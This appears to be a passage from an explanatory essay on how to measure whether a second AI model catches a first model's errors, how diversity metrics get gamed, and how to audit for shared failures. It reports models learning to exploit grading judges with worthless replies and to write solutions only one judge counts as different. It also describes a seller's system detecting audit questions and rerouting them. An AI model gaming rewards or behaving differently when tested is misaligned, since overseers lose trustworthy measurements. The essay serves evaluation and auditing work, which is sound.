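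Call this wrapper D, and suppose each question has four options. In the simplest case, D changes A's answer to a different wrong option on 100 of the 200 questions A fails. D and A are then right and wrong on the same questions, so their error consistency is 1, their joint error rate is 20% and D corrects none of A's errors. But the share of joint failures on which they choose the same wrong option falls from 100% to 50%, and CAPA based on chosen answers falls from 1 to 0.71. C, which corrects 50 of A's errors, has the same CAPA if it picks A's wrong option whenever both fail.

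Tieman and Markou's measure of shared failure can be gamed with both tricks. Before their correction for chance, an exact copy of A would have a 100% rate of identical wrong answers. Swapping wrong answers reduces it to 50% for D, and adding easy errors reduces it to 67% for B.

A real wrapper would also change some right answers. If A's first choice is right more often than its second, D would lose more right answers than it gained, but the net loss could be small because the two options are nearly tied.

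### When different wrong answers help

Models can vote more accurately as a group when their wrong answers differ. If two of five models are right, the right answer wins if the other three each choose a different wrong option, but loses if they all choose the same one. In Kim's results for groups of four, no group beat its best member when the right answer needed more than half the votes, but 4.52% did when it needed only more votes than any other answer. The difference comes from questions on which two members were right and the other two gave different wrong answers.

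Baek, Estornell and colleagues (2026), in *D-FUSEr*, train models to spread out their errors. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. A vote over many samples will choose the wrong answer. If the 60% is instead split equally among three wrong answers, the right answer wins, although a single sample is still right only 40% of the time.

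Baek and colleagues reward a model during training for varying its mistakes and prove that a higher reward means higher expected accuracy in a majority vote. In a second method, the model also names the wrong answer it predicts is most common, so that the system can give that answer less weight. Both methods made voting more accurate across three model families and four benchmarks without making individual answers less accurate.

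This is good evidence that differences between wrong answers can be valuable. But the vote can only pick the right answer if some samples or models give it. A and D fail the same 200 questions, so the right answer would have to come from other voters. With only one other voter, the best result on the questions where A and D give different wrong answers would be a three-way tie.

Disagreement can help flag errors even when neither model has the right answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested several ways of using a second model to detect a first model's errors. The simplest was to check whether the two models' answers differed. They scored each method by how often it would rank a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5. Comparing answers scored 0.756 on general-knowledge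 questions (MMLU) and 0.898 on school mathematics.

D would score 0.75 by this measure because it disagrees with A on half of A's errors and none of A's correct answers. However, D disagrees only where A is uncertain, and a developer could read that uncertainty directly from A's probabilities. When A is confident and wrong, D gives the same wrong answer.

A separate model can catch some of those confident errors. Gorbett and Jana also measured how improbable the wording of the first model's answer was under a second model. On MMLU, this measure scored 0.727 on average, compared with 0.595 for the first model's own uncertainty. But on trivia questions without a supporting passage, the first model's uncertainty did slightly better, at 0.779 against 0.750. The second model's measure was also weaker when both models made the same error. With one pair of almost equally accurate models, it scored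 0.42 on trivia questions with a passage, which is worse than guessing.

A simple comparison of answers would miss most joint failures, judging by the rates of identical wrong answers given earlier. It would flag only about 40% of them on HELM, based on Kim and colleagues' average, and about 13% on the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*

Adding more models produces more warnings but doesn't identify the right answer. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so comparing all of them would reveal a disagreement on almost every question that any of them got wrong. But their majority vote was right on only 84.3%.

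Grading raises a similar problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. When the judge is wrong on a question, it correctly rejects a different wrong answer, but it also rejects the right one. In their results, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because of shared errors, and underrated more accurate ones. If models make different mistakes from the judge, it overrates them less, but it still underrates a good model by rejecting its right answers.

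### The use decides which disagreement counts

The next table compares the three invented systems on the questions where their answers differ from A's, assuming that B and C choose the same wrong option as A whenever they miss a question that A also misses.

| | Wrapper B | Model C | Wrapper D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that differ from A's | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, A is wrong | 0 | 50 | 100 |
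| Of these, the second system is right | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| CAPA, chosen answers only | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

If a company sends every disagreement with A to a human expert, B, C and D each create 100 reviews. The expert finds none of A's errors with B, 50 with C and 100 with D. D is the best of the three for this purpose, at least in this idealised case, so a metric should count its different wrong answers as useful. The company should measure how many of A's errors the second system flags and how many reviews are wasted on answers A got right.

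If a program has to choose between the two answers without an expert, only C can help, because no other candidate is ever right where A is wrong. The company should then count rescue and damage and ignore differences between wrong answers. But C will help only if the program can recognise enough of C's 50 right answers without accepting too many of its 50 new mistakes.

If the models vote, the value of their giving different wrong answers depends on the other models in the group, so the company should test the whole group under the voting rule it plans to use. B's extra errors on easy questions don't help in any of these cases.

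## Which measures survive being optimised against?

Most of the tricks described so far alter a finished model's answers, but a developer can also reward diversity during training. The measure must then withstand thousands of small adjustments to the model, each made because it raised the score. Lee and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems, first with rewards for varied text and then with a reward from a judge model.

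### Rewarding varied text

Lee and colleagues wanted a model that solves the same problem in different ways, for example with algebra and with geometry. To measure this, they had GPT-5.2 sort a model's correct solutions by approach, then calculated how many different approaches a set of 16 correct solutions contains on average. GPT-5.2's labels matched human labels on 85% of pairs of solutions, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 80%.

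They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 for 100 steps. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. The others added a bonus for solutions that differed from the model's other solutions to the same problem in wording, equations or meaning. The table shows the average number of approaches after training.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.96 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.76 |
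| Correctness and varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Correctness and varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |
| Correctness and varied meaning | 1.85 | 1.51 |

Training narrowed the range of approaches with or without a bonus. When Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B runs with three random seeds, the averages were 1.61 to 1.75 with a bonus and 1.71 without, so the bonuses made no clear difference. On the 7B model, all three bonuses gave lower figures than training for correctness alone. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also found that no bonus preserved the range of approaches on the 3B model.

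The wording and equation scores did stay up when bonuses rewarded them. Between steps 25 and 100 the wording score rose, but 80.6% of the rise came from larger differences in wording between solutions that used the same approach.

Losing approaches can make majority voting less accurate. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave models written plans to follow, to vary the number of approaches while keeping average solution quality constant. With 16 solutions per problem, a majority vote by Qwen2.5-3B was right 58.1% of the time when all the solutions followed one approach and 64.9% when they covered four. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 45.0% and 57.4%.

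These experiments show that a text-based score can stay high while the variety it is meant to measure declines. They compared solutions from only one model, so they don't show how such training affects the failures that two models share.

### Rewarding a judge's verdict

One remedy is to reward variety of approach directly. Lee and colleagues had a Qwen3.5 judge sort the 3B model's correct solutions by approach during training, and they gave larger bonuses to solutions with rarer approaches. They tried three bonus formulas and scored the results with both the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training.

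| Training | Approaches, Qwen judge | Approaches, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.03 | 2.30 |
| Correctness only | 1.70 | 1.79 |
| Correctness and judge's bonus (three formulas) | 1.66–1.79 | 1.43–1.50 |

The bonus did not raise even the Qwen judge's score above its starting point. With one formula, the Qwen judge's score fell by 18% during training and GPT-5.2's fell by 38%. Compared with training for correctness alone, the bonus left the Qwen judge's count about the same and cut GPT-5.2's by 16–20%. The model had apparently learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge counted as different. Lee and colleagues ran this experiment on a single small model, so larger models might behave differently.

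A held-out judge exposed the problem here only because it did not share the training judge's weakness. A close relative of the Qwen judge might have accepted the same false distinctions, so choosing a held-out judge raises the same question as choosing a second model.

A judge can agree closely with human labels and still be unsafe to use as a reward. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied judges that mark mathematical answers right or wrong. Some accept worthless replies, such as a single bracket or the words "Thought process:". Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was easier to exploit. Models trained on hard problems learned to exploit it in all three runs, but learned to exploit the other in only one of three.

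Lyu and colleagues could predict which kind of worthless reply a model would first use to exploit the judge. They multiplied how often the untrained model produced each kind by how often the judge accepted it. If a model writes 256 replies per training step, 2% of them are of a certain kind, and the judge accepts 60% of those, that kind earns about three rewards per step. In all 12 main runs in which a model exploited the judge, it began with the kind that ranked highest on this measure. Ranking by the judge's acceptance rate alone gave the right answer in only six.

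The researchers had to plant the patterns in the models' earlier training data, because the original model almost never produced them and did not learn to exploit the judge in 300 steps. Text-based diversity scores are probably easier to exploit, because models constantly reword their solutions but rarely produce a new approach, and the score rewards most rewordings.

Fixing a single flaw may not help much. In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time the model exploited another. But one judge accepted each of the 14 patterns at most 0.4% of the time, and no model exploited it. Anyone who plans to use a judge as a reward can audit it this way first, although the audit covers only the flaws the auditor thinks to test.

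### Checking what a program does

When the answer is a computer program, a tester can check whether the program uses the method it claims. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers*, trained models to write programs for planning problems such as routing and scheduling. The model begins each reply by naming one of three strategies: calling a standard solver, running an exact algorithm, or using a heuristic search for a good solution that may not be the best.

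Correct programs earn a bonus for using an uncommon strategy, equal to

bonus = −log(share of correct programs using the strategy) / log(number of correct programs).

If seven of eight correct programs call a solver and one uses a heuristic, the heuristic program gets a diversity bonus of 1 and the others get 0.06 each. A model could get the larger bonus by calling a solver and labelling the program "heuristic". To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues check each label against the reply. A program labelled as a heuristic must show some sign of heuristic search and must not call a solver. A program whose label fails the check gets no bonus and is left out when calculating the others' bonuses.

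The check for solver calls uses only the code, so a model can't pass it by changing its explanation. The evidence for the other two strategies includes keywords, some of them in the explanation, so a model might get an exact algorithm classified as a heuristic by describing it with heuristic keywords.

The reward also includes a smaller bonus for programs with unusual running times, which a model could earn by writing needlessly slow code. Zhang and colleagues reran the programs to check for this and found running times similar to those of the untrained model's programs.

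The extra variety seems to have been useful. Averaged over four benchmarks, at least one of eight attempts was right on 62.3% of problems with the diversity bonuses, compared with 58.5% without them. Some of that gain reflects better individual attempts, since the accuracy of a single attempt also rose, from 42.6% to 45.6%.

Two of the text bonuses that Lee and colleagues tested, for wording and equations, also went only to correct solutions, so requiring correctness does not explain the difference between the studies. The results more likely differed because switching from a solver to a heuristic changes what the program computes, while rewording a solution does not. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

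### Image classifiers trained to differ

Researchers who build image classifiers had similar trouble with a diversity measure while trying to defend against adversarial examples. These are images with changes that are too small for people to notice but make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attack on one network often works on others, so averaging several networks offers limited protection unless they have different weaknesses.

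Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three networks together and rewarded them for disagreeing about wrong answers. For each image, the method sets aside the probability each network gives the correct class, then compares how they divide the remainder among the wrong classes. The diversity score is 1 if the networks favour entirely different wrong classes and 0 if any two divide the remainder identically. All three can still choose the correct class, and the ensemble's ordinary error rate barely changed (6.56%, compared with 6.78% without the reward).

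Pang and colleagues tested both ensembles on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using one standard attack that refines its changes to an image step by step. With the attack limited to ten small steps, the diverse ensemble was right on 48.4% of images and the ordinary ensemble on 23.4%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues suspected that the attack had stopped too early (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). They used the networks Pang and colleagues had released and strengthened the attack in stages, without allowing larger changes to the images.

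| Attack | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original attack, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A different kind of attack added | 5% |
| That attack repeated | 0% |

Little of this was specific to the defence. Most of the apparent protection disappeared when the ordinary attack ran for long enough. The remaining images needed a different attack, which starts from a heavily altered image the ensemble already misclassifies and moves back towards the original. Pang and colleagues had tried many attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that three of the main ones were nearly the same, so if one failed the others probably would too.

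The three networks may still have favoured different wrong classes on ordinary photographs, which is what the reward encouraged, but an intensive search still found images that fooled the ensemble.

Two other defences that combined several networks also failed. Accuracy under attack fell from a reported 57% to under 5% for one and from 13.5% to 1.5% for the other. Altogether, Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defences. The original researchers had tested nearly all of these with attacks tailored to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques might still have value.

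Later methods aim more directly at shared weaknesses. *TRS* (2021) trains networks so that the input changes most damaging to one are less damaging to the others. The paper also discusses the failure of Pang's ensemble under longer attacks and describes DVERGE, which trains each network on images generated to exploit a different network in the group. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists six methods from this line of research and proposes another. Researchers usually test these methods by measuring transfer, which is how often an attack built for one network also works on another. For language models, the equivalent is the share of one model's failures that another model repeats.

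### When the reward matches the goal

Rewarding differences between errors can work. Baek and colleagues prove in *D-FUSEr* that their reward for varied mistakes rises exactly when the expected accuracy of a majority vote rises, so training can't raise the reward without improving the vote, at least on the training questions and with a correct answer key. Lee and colleagues' rewards were not linked to their goal in this way.

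The guarantee holds only for some uses of the answers. Baek and colleagues extend it to systems in which a model repeatedly revises its answers, but it does not cover a second model correcting the first one's mistakes.

A company that wants a second model to check the first can directly measure how often the second corrects the first's mistakes. This is still easy to fake if the second model's maker knows the questions, because the maker can train the model on the answers. A test that survives optimisation therefore needs questions the maker has not seen.

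### A held-out test of shared failures

Suppose a company uses model A and is considering model B as a check on it. The company, or an auditor working for it, could test B as follows:

1. Collect new questions that B's maker has not seen, and run A on them to find its failures.
2. Confirm each failure by running A several more times, and keep only the ones that recur.
3. Choose control questions that A reliably answers correctly, matched to the failures for difficulty. Other models, unrelated to A or B, should determine the difficulty.
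4. Run B on the failures and controls in random order, with nothing to show which is which.
5. Compare B's failure rates on the two sets.

In an invented example, B fails on 150 of A's 200 confirmed failures (75%) and 40 of 200 controls (20%). The 75% matters more to the company, because B would miss three quarters of A's persistent errors. The controls help explain why B misses them. If B shared only a tendency to fail on difficult questions with A, it should fail about 20% of both sets. The gap is 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 47 to 63.

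Part of the gap may come from imperfect matching. A question that A repeatedly fails may be harder than the other models' results suggest, so even an unrelated model might do worse on the failures than on the controls. The auditor can check this by running the same test on an unrelated reference model of similar accuracy. The next table shows invented results for such a model, along with the results to expect from several ways of manufacturing diversity on four-option questions.

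| System tested | Confirmed failures it also fails (of 200) | Controls it fails (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of A | 200 | 0 |
| A with its wrong answers swapped for other wrong answers | 200 | 0 |
| A with 20% of its answers replaced at random | 190 | 30 |
| Model B | 150 | 40 |
| Random guessing | 150 | 150 |
| Unrelated reference model | 70 | 40 |

The reference model's gap is 15 points, so imperfect matching could explain about that much of B's 55.

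The auditor needs both columns to detect random guessing. A guesser repeats no more of A's failures than B does, but it gets three quarters of the controls wrong. On questions with free-form answers, guessing would correct almost none of A's failures.

The gap between the columns is a poor target for optimisation. If B's maker deliberately made it fail another 110 controls, B would fail 150 questions in each set and the gap would disappear, even though B had become worse. The company should therefore set a separate limit for each column and use the gap only to diagnose the cause of the failures. To reduce the first column, the maker has to make B answer more of A's failures correctly, which makes B more useful if the questions are new. Too much guessing would push the second column over its limit.

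### Why the failures need confirming

A search for A's failures also picks up questions that A got wrong by chance. Suppose it finds 300 failures, of which 200 are persistent and 100 are slips that A would repeat only 10% of the time. If B also fails on 75% of the persistent failures and 20% of the slips, it fails on 170 of the 300, or 57%. Unless A is retested to confirm its failures, B will look considerably more independent than it is.

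The same mistake would make even an exact copy of A look useful. A second run of A would repeat the 200 persistent failures and about 10 of the slips, so it would seem to correct 30% of A's errors. Those corrections are real, but the company could get them by running A again. Testing B on A's confirmed failures shows what B adds beyond a rerun.

The confirming runs should not include the run that found the failure. One reasonable rule is to keep a question if A fails it in at least four of five new runs. That would keep about 98% of the failures that recur 95% of the time and fewer than one in 2,000 of the slips in the example. Some of the runs should reword the question, since a model can repeat an accidental error when the wording is identical.

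The answer-key mistakes discussed in the previous section make up a larger share of failures after confirmation. If the key is wrong for 2% of 3,000 questions, and A gives the true answer to 90% of those 60, then 54 correct answers will look like persistent failures. Someone needs to check the key for every confirmed failure, which is much less work than checking all 3,000.

### What zero shared failures would prove

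Even if B answered all 200 confirmed failures correctly, its true failure rate on such questions might not be zero. If the rate were p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 trials. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

The limit is more informative about everyday use if the auditor found the failures by running A on a random sample of the company's questions. If 3,000 such questions produced the 200 confirmed failures, A and B would share persistent failures on at most about 0.1% of all questions. Testing B only on A's failures gives the same limit as running it on all 3,000 questions, with much less computing, because a question that A gets right can't be a shared failure. The test still needs controls to show how often B is wrong where A is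 right.

A search that targets A's weak points will find failures faster, but they won't be a random sample, so the limit will apply only to the kinds of failure the search tends to find.

### How the test can fail

**Leaked questions.** Suppose B's maker obtains half of the 200 confirmed failures and trains B to answer them. B's failure rate drops from 75% to 37.5% on the full set but stays at 75% on the other half. Comparing B's results on old and newly written questions would reveal this, but an auditor who reuses questions can't rule it out. Keeping the questions secret is not enough if the maker can submit many versions of B and see each score. With 200 questions, a measured failure rate of 75% has a standard error of about 3 points. If 20 equally good versions had independent errors of that size, the lowest measured failure rate would be about 69% by luck. Auditors should limit the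 number of submissions and test the chosen version on a fresh set.

**Test detection.** A seller's program could detect an auditor's account, or the typical format of a test question, and send the test questions to a stronger model. An auditor can make this harder by using an ordinary customer account and mixing the test questions with normal requests. Questions from the company's own records are the hardest to detect, while artificial questions from an automated search are much easier.

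**A search that finds one kind of failure.** A's 200 failures may have far fewer than 200 causes. In the coding experiment by Ron and colleagues described earlier, most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. If A's failures come from 20 misunderstandings, and B shares each one either completely or not at all, the test has only about 20 independent results. The margin of error around 75% then grows from 6 points to 19. If B made no errors, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 15% rather than 1.5%. Auditors should group the failures by cause and use several different ways of searching. They should not count variants of one search, such as the three similar attacks on Pang's ensemble, as separate evidence.

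Tramèr and colleagues also conclude that nobody can fully automate a good attack, because each defence needs an attack tailored to it. An auditor who learns that B is a prompt around a known base model should search for that model's weaknesses, and one who learns that B uses a solver should look for problems that people often translate wrongly into the solver's format. A fixed set of tests takes less work and makes models easier to compare, but makers can optimise their models against it.

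If an attacker might choose the questions, the auditor should also search for inputs that defeat A and B together under the rule that combines their answers. This search can show that dangerous shared failures exist, but not how common they are in ordinary use, because the auditor chose the questions to defeat both models. A company that faces both accidents and attackers needs separate results for each.

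Most of the cost in the example is human work, because someone has to write or collect 3,000 new questions and grade A's answers to all of them. This is especially true in fields where only experts can tell whether an answer is right. The five confirming runs for each of 300 apparent failures add only 1,500 answers, and B answers just 400 questions. Where answer keys already exist, the cost can be small. Lee and colleagues spent about $110 on GPT-5.2 to select suitable problems from a set of 7,500, and about $7 to count the approaches each trained model used.

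The auditor can also stop early if B does badly. If B also fails on 18 of the first 20 of A's confirmed failures, taken in random order, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 68% to 99%. That is enough to reject B as a check on A, but approving B would take the full test.
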